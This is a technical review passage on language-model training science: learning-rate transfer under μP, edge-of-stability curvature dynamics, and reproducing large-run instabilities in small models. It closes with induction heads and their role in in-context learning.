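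It is harder to reconcile with the results of Zhou and colleagues, who also searched for separate learning rates for the embeddings, output layer, router and hidden weights. Each one's best value was close to the single best rate for the whole model, so tuning them separately gained almost nothing. The narrow range of widths may explain part of this. Zhou's models kept a constant ratio of width to depth, so the number of parameters grows roughly as the cube of the width, and going from 550 million to 3 billion parameters widens the model by only about 1.8 times. Under μP, the ratio between the embedding and hidden learning rates would change by the same factor, which is easy to miss when neighbouring learning rates in the search differ by factors of up to three.

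### Hybrid architectures

Some recent language models combine attention with state-space layers, which process long inputs with less computation by carrying a fixed-size summary of the text from token to token. Several operations inside these layers violate the conditions that μP theory requires. In 2024 Chennuru Vankadara and colleagues derived special scaling rules for them.

Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, compared the original μP with those special rules and with the standard parametrization, using seven arrangements of attention and state-space blocks at widths 256, 512 and 1,024. With the original μP, the best base learning rate was 1.0 in all 21 cases, or about 0.001 for hidden layers at width 1,024. The best rate shifted with width in all seven arrangements under the standard parametrization and, under the full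 special rules, in all six that contained state-space layers. The original μP also transferred without changes to Nemotron-H, a hybrid that NVIDIA designed for production use.

All of Seo's attention blocks use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Hyperparameters transferred as well in the attention-only arrangement as in the others, so grouped-query attention seems to need no separate scaling rule at these widths.

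Engineers usually check a μP implementation by training for a few steps at several widths and confirming that the typical size of each layer's activations doesn't change with width. On the hybrids, however, every parametrization failed this check, including the one whose learning rates transferred perfectly, so passing it is apparently not necessary for transfer.

The main sweeps ran for only 2,000 steps, or about 16 million tokens. The learning rates on the grid were about a factor of three apart, so a perfect score means only that the best rate didn't move by a full grid step. A finer search found that the loss was nearly flat between 0.5 and 1.5. At 1.24 billion parameters, the sweep covered about 490 million tokens, and the longest runs, of up to 25 billion tokens, used the transferred rate without testing alternatives. Seo's team found that removing weight decay changed the loss by at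 most 0.4%, but they note that weight decay needs more than 2,000 steps to take effect. Their result therefore doesn't contradict Kosson's.

Not all developers of hybrid models use μP for transfer. Seo and colleagues report that the Falcon-H1 team, which built a family of models with up to 34 billion parameters, tuned 35 separate multipliers to keep training stable and improve performance.

### Batch size and training length

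The theory keeps the number of training steps and the dataset fixed as width goes to infinity, but in pretraining, developers give larger models more data. In Zhou's fitted formula, going from 200 to 500 billion tokens lowers the best learning rate by about 27% at a fixed model size. A developer who tunes a proxy on a short run and copies the learning rate to a long one may therefore start with too high a rate, even if the width rule is accurate.

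*Tensor Programs V* tests hyperparameter transfer across depth, batch size, sequence length and training time, but offers no theory for it. On small transformers, the best settings held fairly steady once the proxy model had a width of about 256, four layers, batches of 32, sequences of 128 tokens and 5,000 training steps. The best initial weight size did not carry over between depths, and transfer across depth worked only in transformers that normalize the input to each layer rather than its output. The square-root rule for Adam is also a reason to retune after a large change in batch size.

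### Why the best settings might settle early

μTransfer is useful only if the best learning rate settles at a smaller width than the loss does. The proxy must be wide enough for its best learning rate to match the target's, but narrow enough that its loss is still much worse, or there would be no reason to train the larger model. The BERT and GPT-3 experiments show that such widths exist, but *Tensor Programs V* leaves open why they do. Seo and colleagues credit Hayou (2026) with the first formal proof that settings transfer across width, though the proof covers only linear networks.

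One possible reason, which has little to do with aligned updates, is that large models are less sensitive to their hyperparameters, as Lourie and colleagues argue. Kalra and Barkeshli's measurements under μP are consistent with this view, since the fit implies that the penalty for a slightly wrong learning rate shrinks as the model gets wider. Everett's finding that the standard parametrization works as well as μP when each layer has a suitably scaled learning rate also suggests that μP is one of several recipes that work.

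Developers can tune the learning rate on a narrow model and reuse it on a wide one if they lower the hidden layers' rate as width increases, keep the embeddings' rate high and adjust weight decay to match. The evidence is weaker for the explanation that weight updates stay aligned with their inputs throughout training.

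## Edge of stability and small copies of large training failures (from 2021)

Hyperparameter transfer helps a developer find a good learning rate for a large model, but it doesn't explain what makes a learning rate too high. Optimization textbooks explain this by sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss surface (the top eigenvalue of its Hessian). Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that networks spend most of their training at the level of sharpness where the textbooks predict training should fail.

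### Where the limit comes from

Suppose the loss is ½ax², a valley with curvature a and its lowest point at x = 0. The gradient is ax, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves x to

x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηa. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires a < 2/η.

With a curvature of 20, the highest stable learning rate is 0.1. At 0.09, each step multiplies x by −0.8, so x jumps from one side of the valley to the other, and after ten steps the error is 11% of what it was. At 0.11, each step multiplies x by −1.2, and after ten steps the error is about six times what it was. With many parameters, each eigenvector of the Hessian behaves like a separate valley. The steepest valley sets the limit, so training is stable only if the sharpness is below 2/η.

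### Sharpness rises to the limit and stays there

In their main experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They computed every gradient on all 5,000 images and used a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the sharpness limit at 200. The sharpness rose to 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, farther each time, as they would in the simple valley. About 215 steps later, the loss spiked.

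In a true quadratic the swings would have kept growing, but the network's loss went back to falling, with many small rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. The team called the rise in sharpness progressive sharpening and the hovering the edge of stability. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at the new limit of 300.

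The same pattern appeared in fully connected and convolutional networks, and in a small transformer trained on Wikipedia text. Momentum changes the formula for the limit, and with momentum the sharpness levelled off at the new limit. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually dropped at the end of training, once the network was confident in its answers.

A very small learning rate would avoid the edge, but training would take far too long. For a VGG network on CIFAR-10, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when the learning rate was small enough to keep it below the limit. A stable rate would have to be below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at a rate of 0.16.

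This is a problem for much of optimization theory, because many proofs that gradient descent converges assume that the sharpness stays below 2/η. Cohen and colleagues did not know why progressive sharpening happens, but they found less of it in wider networks. That fits the lazy regime, where curvature hardly changes during training as the width goes to infinity.

### Why the loss doesn't blow up

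The usual explanation for why training doesn't diverge is self-stabilization, which Damian and colleagues (2022) modelled mathematically. When the weights swing across a valley at a distance x from its floor, the loss rises by about ½Sx², where S is the sharpness. S varies along the valley, so gradient descent on this extra loss also pushes the weights towards places where S is smaller. This push grows with x², so small swings have little effect, but large ones move the weights into a flatter part of the valley. Once S is below 2/η, the swings die down, the push disappears, and progressive sharpening starts again.

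Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, built a simple function with the same behaviour and proved, for a large region around the solution, why training ends with a sharpness just below 2/η. Training can also converge despite a large sharpness on matrix factorization and other well-understood problems, but the final sharpness is often much further below 2/η.

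### Small batches and Adam

The 2/η rule is for full-batch gradient descent, so it can't carry over unchanged to language models. With small batches, the curvature differs from one batch to the next. Suppose the curvature of the simple valley averages 20, with a standard deviation of 10. Each step then multiplies the average squared error by

(1 − 20η)² + (10η)²

This reaches 1 at η = 0.08, below the limit of 0.1 that applies without noise. At a fixed learning rate, noisy training therefore becomes unstable at a lower average curvature. Cohen and colleagues found that with SGD the sharpness doesn't always settle at a fixed value, but that small batches and high learning rates lead to lower sharpness. Keskar's team had already seen this with small batches.

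Adam changes the limit in another way. Because it rescales each parameter's step, the relevant curvature is that of the loss after the same rescaling, called preconditioned sharpness. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, derive the limit for Adam with weight decay:

(2/η − γ) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

Here γ is the weight decay and β₁ is the momentum setting, usually 0.9, which makes the second factor 19 and the limit about 38/η. Weight decay barely changes the limit. At η = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, it lowers it from 38,000 to 37,998.

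Adam can also get back below the limit through a change in either the curvature or the rescaling. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) summarizes later work by Cohen's team, which found that which one changes depends on how quickly Adam updates its average of squared gradients. When the average updates slowly, the curvature has to fall and the loss spikes on the way, but when it updates quickly, Adam's step sizes shrink instead and the loss doesn't spike.

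### Measurements on language models

For several years the evidence came only from models with at most about 25 million parameters, because sharpness takes a lot of memory and computation to measure. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested GPT-style models of 43 to 787 million parameters trained with AdamW. At each of more than 3,000 checkpoints, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and simulated further training on it at a range of learning rates. If the simulation diverges at a rate close to the one in use, the run is at the edge. In one example, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times.

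They first had to fix a separate problem, which was that the loss surface always curved slightly downwards in some directions, where the approximation blows up at any learning rate. After the early part of training, this negative curvature was at most a tenth as large as the sharpness. They called this the edge of convexity and added a term to cancel the negative curvature before running the simulations.

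Most runs were at the edge of stability for much of training. Training left the edge when the learning rate fell far enough, and sometimes did not return. It also stayed away from the edge when the batch was small. One small model trained near the edge with batches of 512 and 1,024, but later simulations with batches of 256 stayed stable at every learning rate tested. Across five datasets, the edge appeared at larger batch sizes where the critical batch size was larger. Five datasets are weak evidence of a correlation, and the team adjusted the learning rate and other settings along with the batch size, so batch size alone may not be the cause.

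OLMo-2 7B is the largest model in these studies with published curvature measurements over most of its training. Kalra and colleagues measured its critical sharpness, defined as 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which the next step would increase the loss. This measure takes less compute, since finding η_c requires five or six evaluations of the loss. OLMo-2's critical sharpness fell early on, then rose through the rest of its 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and a further stage on 50 billion tokens.

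This is good evidence for progressive sharpening at 7 billion parameters, but weaker evidence for the edge of stability. The learning rate fell for most of the run, so the stability limit was rising too, and the measurements don't show that the sharpness was at that limit. Kalra and colleagues showed it staying near the limit only in their own, smaller runs. Critical sharpness also measures curvature only along the direction of the update, so it can be well below the true sharpness.

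The team also used the measure to choose training data. They asked how large a training step on a mixture of mathematics and general web text could be before it hurt the model's performance on other text. The measure suggested that about 70% of the mixture should be web text. In short training runs, about 60% web text gave the best balance between mathematics and general knowledge.

In the simple valley, when η is exactly 2/a, a step leaves the loss unchanged, the next step exactly reverses it, and training is on the border of instability. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, found that these do not all happen at the same point in language models of up to 1 billion parameters trained with Muon. A version of sharpness suited to Muon still levelled off near its limit. But in the 130-million-parameter runs, the loss stopped falling reliably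 from step to step before that happened, and successive updates were far from reversing each other. They used Muon without momentum, and the version developers normally use, with momentum, could behave differently.

Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Curvature*, tracked preconditioned sharpness in models with billions of parameters by starting each step's estimate from the previous one. Loss spikes coincided with surges in curvature, mostly while the learning rate was still rising, and curvature was higher in deeper models. To keep curvature low, they started training with some layers switched off and turned them on as the learning rate fell. They report fewer instabilities without slower convergence. This is better evidence that curvature causes the spikes than their timing alone, although switching off layers may help for other reasons.

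### Recreating large failures in small models

Wortsman and colleagues started with two failures that other teams had reported in very large models and tried to reproduce them in small ones. Both failures lead to a slow divergence, unlike the sudden spikes described above.

The first is growth in the attention logits, the scores a head gives to each position. Each score is the dot product of a query vector and a key vector, divided by the square root of their dimension. The head's weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so if one logit exceeds the others by 10, its position gets about 22,000 times as much weight as any other, and the head attends to almost nothing else. Dehghani and colleagues (2023) saw this happen in a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, and training failed.

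Their remedy, query-key normalization, applies layer normalization to q and k before the dot product. Without the learned factor that layer normalization includes, each vector's entries then have a typical size of one and its length is √d. The dot product is therefore at most d, and the logit is at most √d, which is 8 for a head with d = 64.

The second failure affects the output logits, the scores that the model turns into a probability for each token:

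pᵢ = e^(yᵢ)/Z, where Z is the sum of e^(yⱼ) over the vocabulary

Adding the same number to every logit yᵢ leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the cross-entropy loss does not stop the logits from drifting together. Google's PaLM team (2022) saw this drift and added a small penalty called z-loss, equal to 0.0001 × (log Z)², where Z is the sum of exp(yᵢ) over all the logits. The penalty keeps log Z close to zero.

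Wortsman's team trained transformers on web text for 100,000 steps, or about 13 billion tokens, at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. Two failures seen in large models also appeared in small ones at high learning rates. In the first, training diverged, and larger models diverged at lower learning rates. Query-key normalization prevented this, and even a model with 1.2 billion parameters then trained well at 0.3. In the second, output logits became very negative late in training, even in a model with only 2.4 million parameters at a learning rate of 0.1. This happened at every size tested when there was no weight decay. Adding z-loss fixed it.

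The same remedies work in small and large models, which is good evidence that the failures have the same causes. Further evidence is that the attention logits grew in both before the loss diverged. μP kept the best learning rate steady across sizes, but didn't remove the need for query-key normalization at high learning rates.

Developers of large models use such remedies. Ramasinghe and colleagues list query-key normalization among the common ways to stabilize large runs, along with clipping queries and keys and soft-capping, which smoothly limits how large logits can get. They cite the 2024 report on Google's Gemma models for soft-capping. They don't list z-loss, and they give little information about how many laboratories use each method.

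### Predicting a failure at 4.8 billion parameters

Wortsman's team then tried to predict a training failure. Every model whose largest attention logit had passed about 10,000 by step 2,000 had diverged. The team plotted the largest logit against model size and fitted a curve for each learning rate. They used the curves to predict that the next larger model, with 4.8 billion parameters, would pass that threshold at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained it without query-key normalization, and it diverged. Its largest logit was also close to the predicted value.

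Another test of the threshold forced the largest logit to chosen values in a model with 10 million parameters. The loss got worse once that logit reached about 1,000. By 10,000, the model did worse than one with no attention or MLP layers, which can only guess the next token from the current one. Because this test changes the logits directly, it is stronger evidence that large logits cause the damage than the correlation across learning rates.

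Trends across model sizes also revealed a problem that the small models didn't have. When Adam rescales a gradient, it adds a small number ε, usually 10⁻⁸, to the divisor to prevent division by zero. Gradients got smaller as models and learning rates got larger. When a gradient's typical size falls to 10⁻⁸, ε halves the update. In the 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3, reducing ε to 10⁻¹⁵ lowered the loss, and raising it to 10⁻⁶ made training diverge. A small model with the usual ε would train normally, so researchers would miss the problem unless they compared its gradients with those of models of other sizes.

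These results seem to conflict with Lourie's finding that large models are less sensitive to their hyperparameters. Wortsman's team measured the average gap between the loss and the best loss across a thousandfold range of learning rates. This gap grew with model size, even with query-key normalization, and grew faster with depth than with width. Lourie's team counted how many random hyperparameter settings came close to the best loss. Both findings can be true if large models tolerate moderate errors in the learning rate but their loss rises more when the rate is far too high.

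### What a small run has to match

A small copy with the same settings as a large run can miss a failure, because the same learning rate produces smaller attention logits in a smaller model. Raising the small model's learning rate gives it logits similar to the large model's, and the size of the logits determines whether training fails. The problem with ε depends on the ratio of the gradient's size to ε, so a small model would need a larger ε to reproduce it.

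For a small model to reproduce the edge of stability seen in a large run, the most important quantity to match seems to be the learning rate relative to the highest stable one. Cai's results suggest that the batch size relative to the critical batch size also needs to be similar. A small test with batches of 256 might not reach the edge, which could lead a researcher to conclude, wrongly, that a larger run wouldn't reach it either. Depth matters too, because curvature grew with depth in Ramasinghe's models, so a shallow model at the same learning rate might never show the loss spikes.

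This approach works only if someone knows which quantity to match. Wortsman's team knew to watch the attention logits because a 22-billion-parameter run had already failed. They found the problem with ε by tracking gradients across model sizes without knowing what would go wrong, which is probably the best a developer can do about failures nobody has seen yet.

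## Induction heads: a copying circuit and its part in in-context learning (from 2021)

Wortsman's team started from failures in very large models and recreated them in small ones. Researchers at Anthropic instead found induction heads in a two-layer transformer and then looked for them in models with billions of parameters. They hoped these heads would explain in-context learning, in which a language model does better on a task because of text in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, if a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations, the model can often translate the next word on the list.

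### The circuit in two layers

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues studied transformers with one or two attention layers and no MLP layers. These networks are simple enough that you can multiply out the weight matrices and see directly how each head responds to each token.

In a one-layer model, leaving position aside, both a head's relevance scores and the information it moves depend only on the tokens:

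score of position j = S(current token, token at j)
effect on the next-token logits = V(token at j)

S and V are tables computed from the weights, each with about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Because V doesn't depend on the current token, the model makes characteristic mistakes. For example, a head that raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in".

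In Elhage's one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied. They attended to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and made those tokens more likely, but training fixed which tokens counted as plausible. Suppose the text is "A B … A" and the right prediction is B. A one-layer head can pick out B only if training has made S(A, B) large. The vector at B's position doesn't encode that A came just before it, so if A and B are the two halves of an invented name, the head can't distinguish B from the other tokens in the text. Attending a fixed number of positions back doesn't help, because the distance to the earlier B varies.

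With two layers, the model can solve the problem in three steps.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it, and adds that token's identity to the stream. The vector at B's position then shows that A came before it.
2. In the second layer, an induction head computes its keys from this added information. At the second A, the query matches the key at B's position.
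3. The induction head copies the token at that position, which raises the probability of B.

The score is now

score of position j = S′(current token, token at j − 1)

where S′ is large whenever the two tokens are the same. The rule doesn't depend on which tokens they are, so it works for pairs that never occurred in training.

Elhage and colleagues tested this on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary text statistics are useless. The induction heads still attended to the right positions. As expected, the weight tables for matching and copying also had mostly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that groups of tokens raise their own scores.

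Other circuits can produce the same behaviour. In GPT-2, the same team saw signs of one in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and a later head attends to the position after it. This circuit works only if the model adds position information to the residual stream, which Elhage's models did not. According to later theory, one layer can also be enough in principle, but only with an exponentially larger hidden dimension.

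### The bump in the loss curve

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads cause most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They followed 34 models through training, from attention-only models with one to six layers up to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. Reading a circuit from the weights is much harder in models with MLP layers, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence and make that token more likely as the next prediction.

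Their measure of in-context learning was how much easier prediction becomes further into a text:

in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

A score of −0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token, in geometric mean, about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Computing the score doesn't require choosing tasks, but it measures something different from few-shot learning, where a prompt contains several worked examples of a task and the model has to complete another.

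In all models with more than one layer, the gap between the two losses grew abruptly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. For a large model, this is 1% to 2% of the way through training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump there. One-layer models did not form induction heads, and their loss curves had no such bump.

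The changes in individual predictions also fit a copying mechanism. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models improved at predicting the end of "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

After the bump, the score stayed roughly constant while the loss at token 50 kept falling. Keeping the same gap below a lower baseline may take additional mechanisms later in training, so Olsson and colleagues trusted their explanation more for the moment of the bump than for the end of training.

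### Causal evidence only in small models

Two sharp changes at the same time could have a common cause. For example, the bump might be the point where models learn to combine heads across layers, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to form together. Olsson's team tested their explanation by changing the architecture. They gave each head a trainable number s between 0 and 1 and mixed the key at each position with the key at the previous one:

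new key at j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

This gives the head the information that a previous-token head would otherwise supply. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they had without the change.

The most direct test was to remove heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing these heads also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLP layers. However, MLP and attention layers can interact, so removing a head doesn't measure its full contribution. The team had no such experiments for its full-scale models.

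Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model met the definition of an induction head on random tokens and also did more abstract things. One followed a sentence across its English, French and German versions. Another handled lines such as "blue pear: 3" and "July bird: 0", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a colour or a month with a fruit or an animal. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the same kind. Olsson and colleagues suggested that such heads match on similar meaning instead of exact tokens, a kind of nearest-neighbour search within the prompt.

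Their own ratings of the evidence that induction heads cause most in-context learning vary a lot by type of model.

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Mixing the keys shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
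| Removing the heads | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| Heads with abstract behaviour | None | None | Shows it is plausible |
| Account of the wiring | Weak | None | None |
| Similarity to smaller models | Not needed | Not needed | Analogy |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rated the evidence for the more modest claim, that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning, as strong and causal in both types of small model and as medium in large models. The large-model observations were also coarser. Some large models had only about 15 saved checkpoints, and two changes are more likely to look simultaneous when there are few points in time.

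### Function-vector heads and few-shot learning

In 2023, Todd et al. and Hendel et al. proposed another mechanism for few-shot learning, in which certain heads produce a vector that represents the task in the prompt, such as giving a word's opposite. Adding this function vector to the model's activations makes the model do the task even without examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared these heads with induction heads in 12 open models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

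The test for function-vector heads first averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. It then used new prompts for the same task, with the answers in the examples shuffled so that they no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with the saved average. The head's score was the resulting increase in the model's output for the correct answer. The score for induction heads was the share of attention that went to the correct token on a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens.

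The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score were mostly different heads. Seven models had no overlap, and the other five had 5% to 15%. Zero overlap is weak evidence of a difference in the smallest model, where the top 2% of 48 heads is a single head, but stronger evidence in the models with about 1,000 heads. The two scores were still correlated. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly by function-vector score.

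Because of this correlation, removing the top induction heads also removes some function-vector activity, which can mislead an experimenter. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the removals but kept any head in the top 2% for the other score. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 language tasks with 10 examples per prompt, and also used Olsson's comparison of losses at tokens 50 and 500.

| Model size | Effect on few-shot accuracy | Effect on the gap between tokens 50 and 500 |
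| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 million | Removing either kind of head has a similar effect | Neither kind matters more than random heads |
| Above 345 million | Function-vector heads matter more, and the difference grows with size | Induction heads matter more, but the difference shrinks with size |
| Above 1 billion | Removing induction heads does about as much harm as removing random heads | Induction heads still matter more |

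Much of the disagreement with Olsson's team therefore comes from the choice of measure. A model can need induction heads to predict later parts of a text but hardly need them to follow examples of a task. Earlier experiments, including one by Bansal and colleagues (2023) on a model with 66 billion parameters, had found that removing induction heads hurts few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt saw the same drop before they separated the two kinds of head, and they attribute it to heads that act as both kinds.

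The scores don't explain why size matters, since induction scores were similar across sizes and function-vector scores showed no clear trend. Llama 2 7B, one of the largest models, had unusually low function-vector scores. In most models, adding a function vector restored most of the accuracy lost when the examples were shuffled, but it didn't in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia.

Induction heads may still matter early in training. In seven Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy started rising at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many of them started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No induction head that became a function-vector head kept its original role. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the function-vector mechanism.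 Testing this would require suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form.

### Predicting when the heads form

If the bump comes so early and at the same point for every model size, something other than size must set its timing. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens each, varying the batch size and the context size (the number of tokens in each training sequence). They also used published Pythia checkpoints of up to about 7 billion parameters. The number of training tokens N at which induction scores start to climb was close to

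N = 573,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the context size. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986, and adding model size did not improve the fit significantly. With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 steps. With batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, as in Pythia, it gives about 820 million tokens, or 390 steps. Larger batches therefore bring the heads on after fewer steps but more tokens. Yin and Steinhardt place the heads at around step 1,000, though they used only eight checkpoints per model and may be dating a later part of the rise.

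The formula may explain why Olsson's models all went through the transition in the same window, provided their batch and context sizes were similar. It also makes the transition one of the easier phenomena to study in a small model, because a 50-million-parameter run with the right batch and context sizes should reach it at the same point as a much larger run. The evidence for this above 350 million parameters comes from a single family of models.

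The formula fits only runs in which the transition happens. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed within a billion training tokens, probably because short sequences seldom contain the same pair of tokens twice. When Aoyama and colleagues changed how often pairs repeated and held batch and context size fixed, more repetition gave stronger heads but didn't change when they started to form.

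Context size had a different effect in a more abstract toy model, where the time until an induction head emerged grew with the square of the context length. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on a task where each prompt lists items with their labels and the model must give the label of one item. Under assumptions that include weights starting at zero, they proved that training moves the weights in only 19 directions, regardless of model size. In experiments, three of these were enough to form an induction head: one for attending from each label to its item, one for matching the query to that item, and one for copying the label.

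In Aoyama's language models, by contrast, induction heads formed in fewer training steps when contexts were longer. The difference probably comes from the training signals. Muşat's task has one prediction per prompt, and a longer list makes the relevant item harder to find. Ordinary text has a prediction at every token, and longer passages contain more repeats to learn from. The toy theory may therefore be right about the circuit but wrong about when it forms in language models.

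### Tracing the heads to training text

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the training examples that produce induction heads in Pythia models of 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate from gradients how a result would change if one training example counted for more. They measured the change in the induction head's score, rather than the usual loss on some test text, and included only that head's weights in the calculation.

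They then retrained the models over the period when the heads form. Removing the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with randomly chosen examples had almost no effect. The influential text was highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, database entries and strings of gibberish. Repetition within an example seems to help the heads form, whereas repeating whole sequences many times did the most damage to copying in Hernandez's experiments on double descent.

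However, the influential examples mostly change how quickly the heads form, not whether they form. The heads' scores still rose when the team ignored a random 95% of the examples in the window, and models trained with and without the influential data ended up with similar scores.

When induction scores rose or fell in these experiments, Olsson's in-context learning score moved in the same direction. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning. It is stronger evidence than seeing both appear in an ordinary training run, but the intervention changed the training data, and repetitive text could also teach the model other ways to use context. The team accepts that hidden common causes remain possible. The score compares losses on early and late tokens, so the experiments don't test few-shot learning or whether function-vector heads need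 induction heads to form.

To test transfer across model sizes, Chen and colleagues asked a language model to describe patterns in the influential examples from the 14-million-parameter model and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this synthetic text to the training data raised induction scores by about 10% to 16% at all four sizes. In the 160-million-parameter model, it worked better than text based on that model's own influential examples, which raised the score by only 2.6%. The researchers also identified influential examples for models of 1 and 7 billion parameters but did not retrain those models, so the causal evidence extends only to 160 million parameters.

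### The claim that transformers learn by gradient descent

Other toy-model work explained in-context learning in terms of a learning algorithm. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained transformers from scratch on linear regression problems. Each prompt contained pairs of an input xᵢ and an output yᵢ = w · xᵢ, followed by a new input x. The hidden vector w was different in every prompt, so the model had to infer it from the examples. It predicted the output for x about as accurately as least squares.

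Akyürek and colleagues (2023) and von Oswald and colleagues (2023) proposed that the network runs gradient descent internally, on a small linear model that exists only in its activations. A short calculation shows how this could work. Start with w = 0 and take one gradient step on the squared error ½ Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)². The new weights and the resulting prediction are

w = η Σ yᵢ xᵢ
prediction = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

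An attention head without the usual softmax, the step that makes attention weights sum to one, can make exactly the same prediction. If its query is x, its keys are xᵢ and its values are ηyᵢ, the head multiplies each value by the dot product of its key and the query, then adds up the results. Further layers can carry out further steps.

The calculation shows that a transformer could perform gradient descent, and von Oswald's team found that simple networks trained on regression ended up with weights close to their construction. They also argued that an induction head can be seen as a special case of the same process. But gradient descent may not be the best description even in the toy setting. Fu and colleagues (2023) reported that a trained transformer's predictions improved from layer to layer much faster than they would under gradient descent, at a rate closer to that of Newton's method,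 which also uses curvature.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) questioned whether any of this applies to pretrained language models. The toy networks trained directly on in-context regression, while a language model learns from ordinary text. The weights in the theoretical constructions also don't resemble those of real models. Reordering the examples doesn't change the sum in the formula, but it often changes a language model's answers. Gradient descent on one example at a time does depend on order, so this difference alone can't rule out every version of the claim. But Shen and colleagues found that in-context learning and gradient descent differed in how sensitive they were to order, and that the two changed LLaMA 7B's output probabilities in different ways.

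Deutch and colleagues (2023) examined earlier evidence that a prompt and a fine-tuning step change a language model's activations in similar ways. That evidence was weak, because they found comparable similarity in untrained models, which can't learn in context. They also partly defended the comparison between in-context learning and gradient descent. Information in a prompt passes through the layers in order, while ordinary gradient descent updates early layers using information from later ones. A version of gradient descent without this mismatch was more similar to in-context learning.

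The regression results show what transformers can learn when their training consists of regression problems, but they give little reason to think that language models learn tasks from a prompt by gradient descent. Defenders can reasonably say that a pretrained model might run some other learning algorithm inside its activations, which tests against ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't detect, but that claim is much vaguer than the formula above.

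### The circuit's role in large models

Induction heads are easy to find in large models. Olsson's team found them in a model with 13 billion parameters, and Yin and Steinhardt found them at every size they tested. They also occur in models with a newer kind of attention, used in DeepSeek's large models, that compresses keys and values to save memory. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained one such model with 114 million parameters and detected five induction heads, all in the same layer. They suggest that compression forces the heads into one layer, but they didn't train a model with ordinary attention for comparison.

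*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) also gives causal evidence that models above a billion parameters use induction heads for tasks close to copying. In its experiment, models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters had to learn patterns in artificial token sequences. With all induction heads disabled, the two smaller models predicted at chance level. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but still beat chance, so it had some other way to learn part of the pattern. Disabling the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little or no effect.

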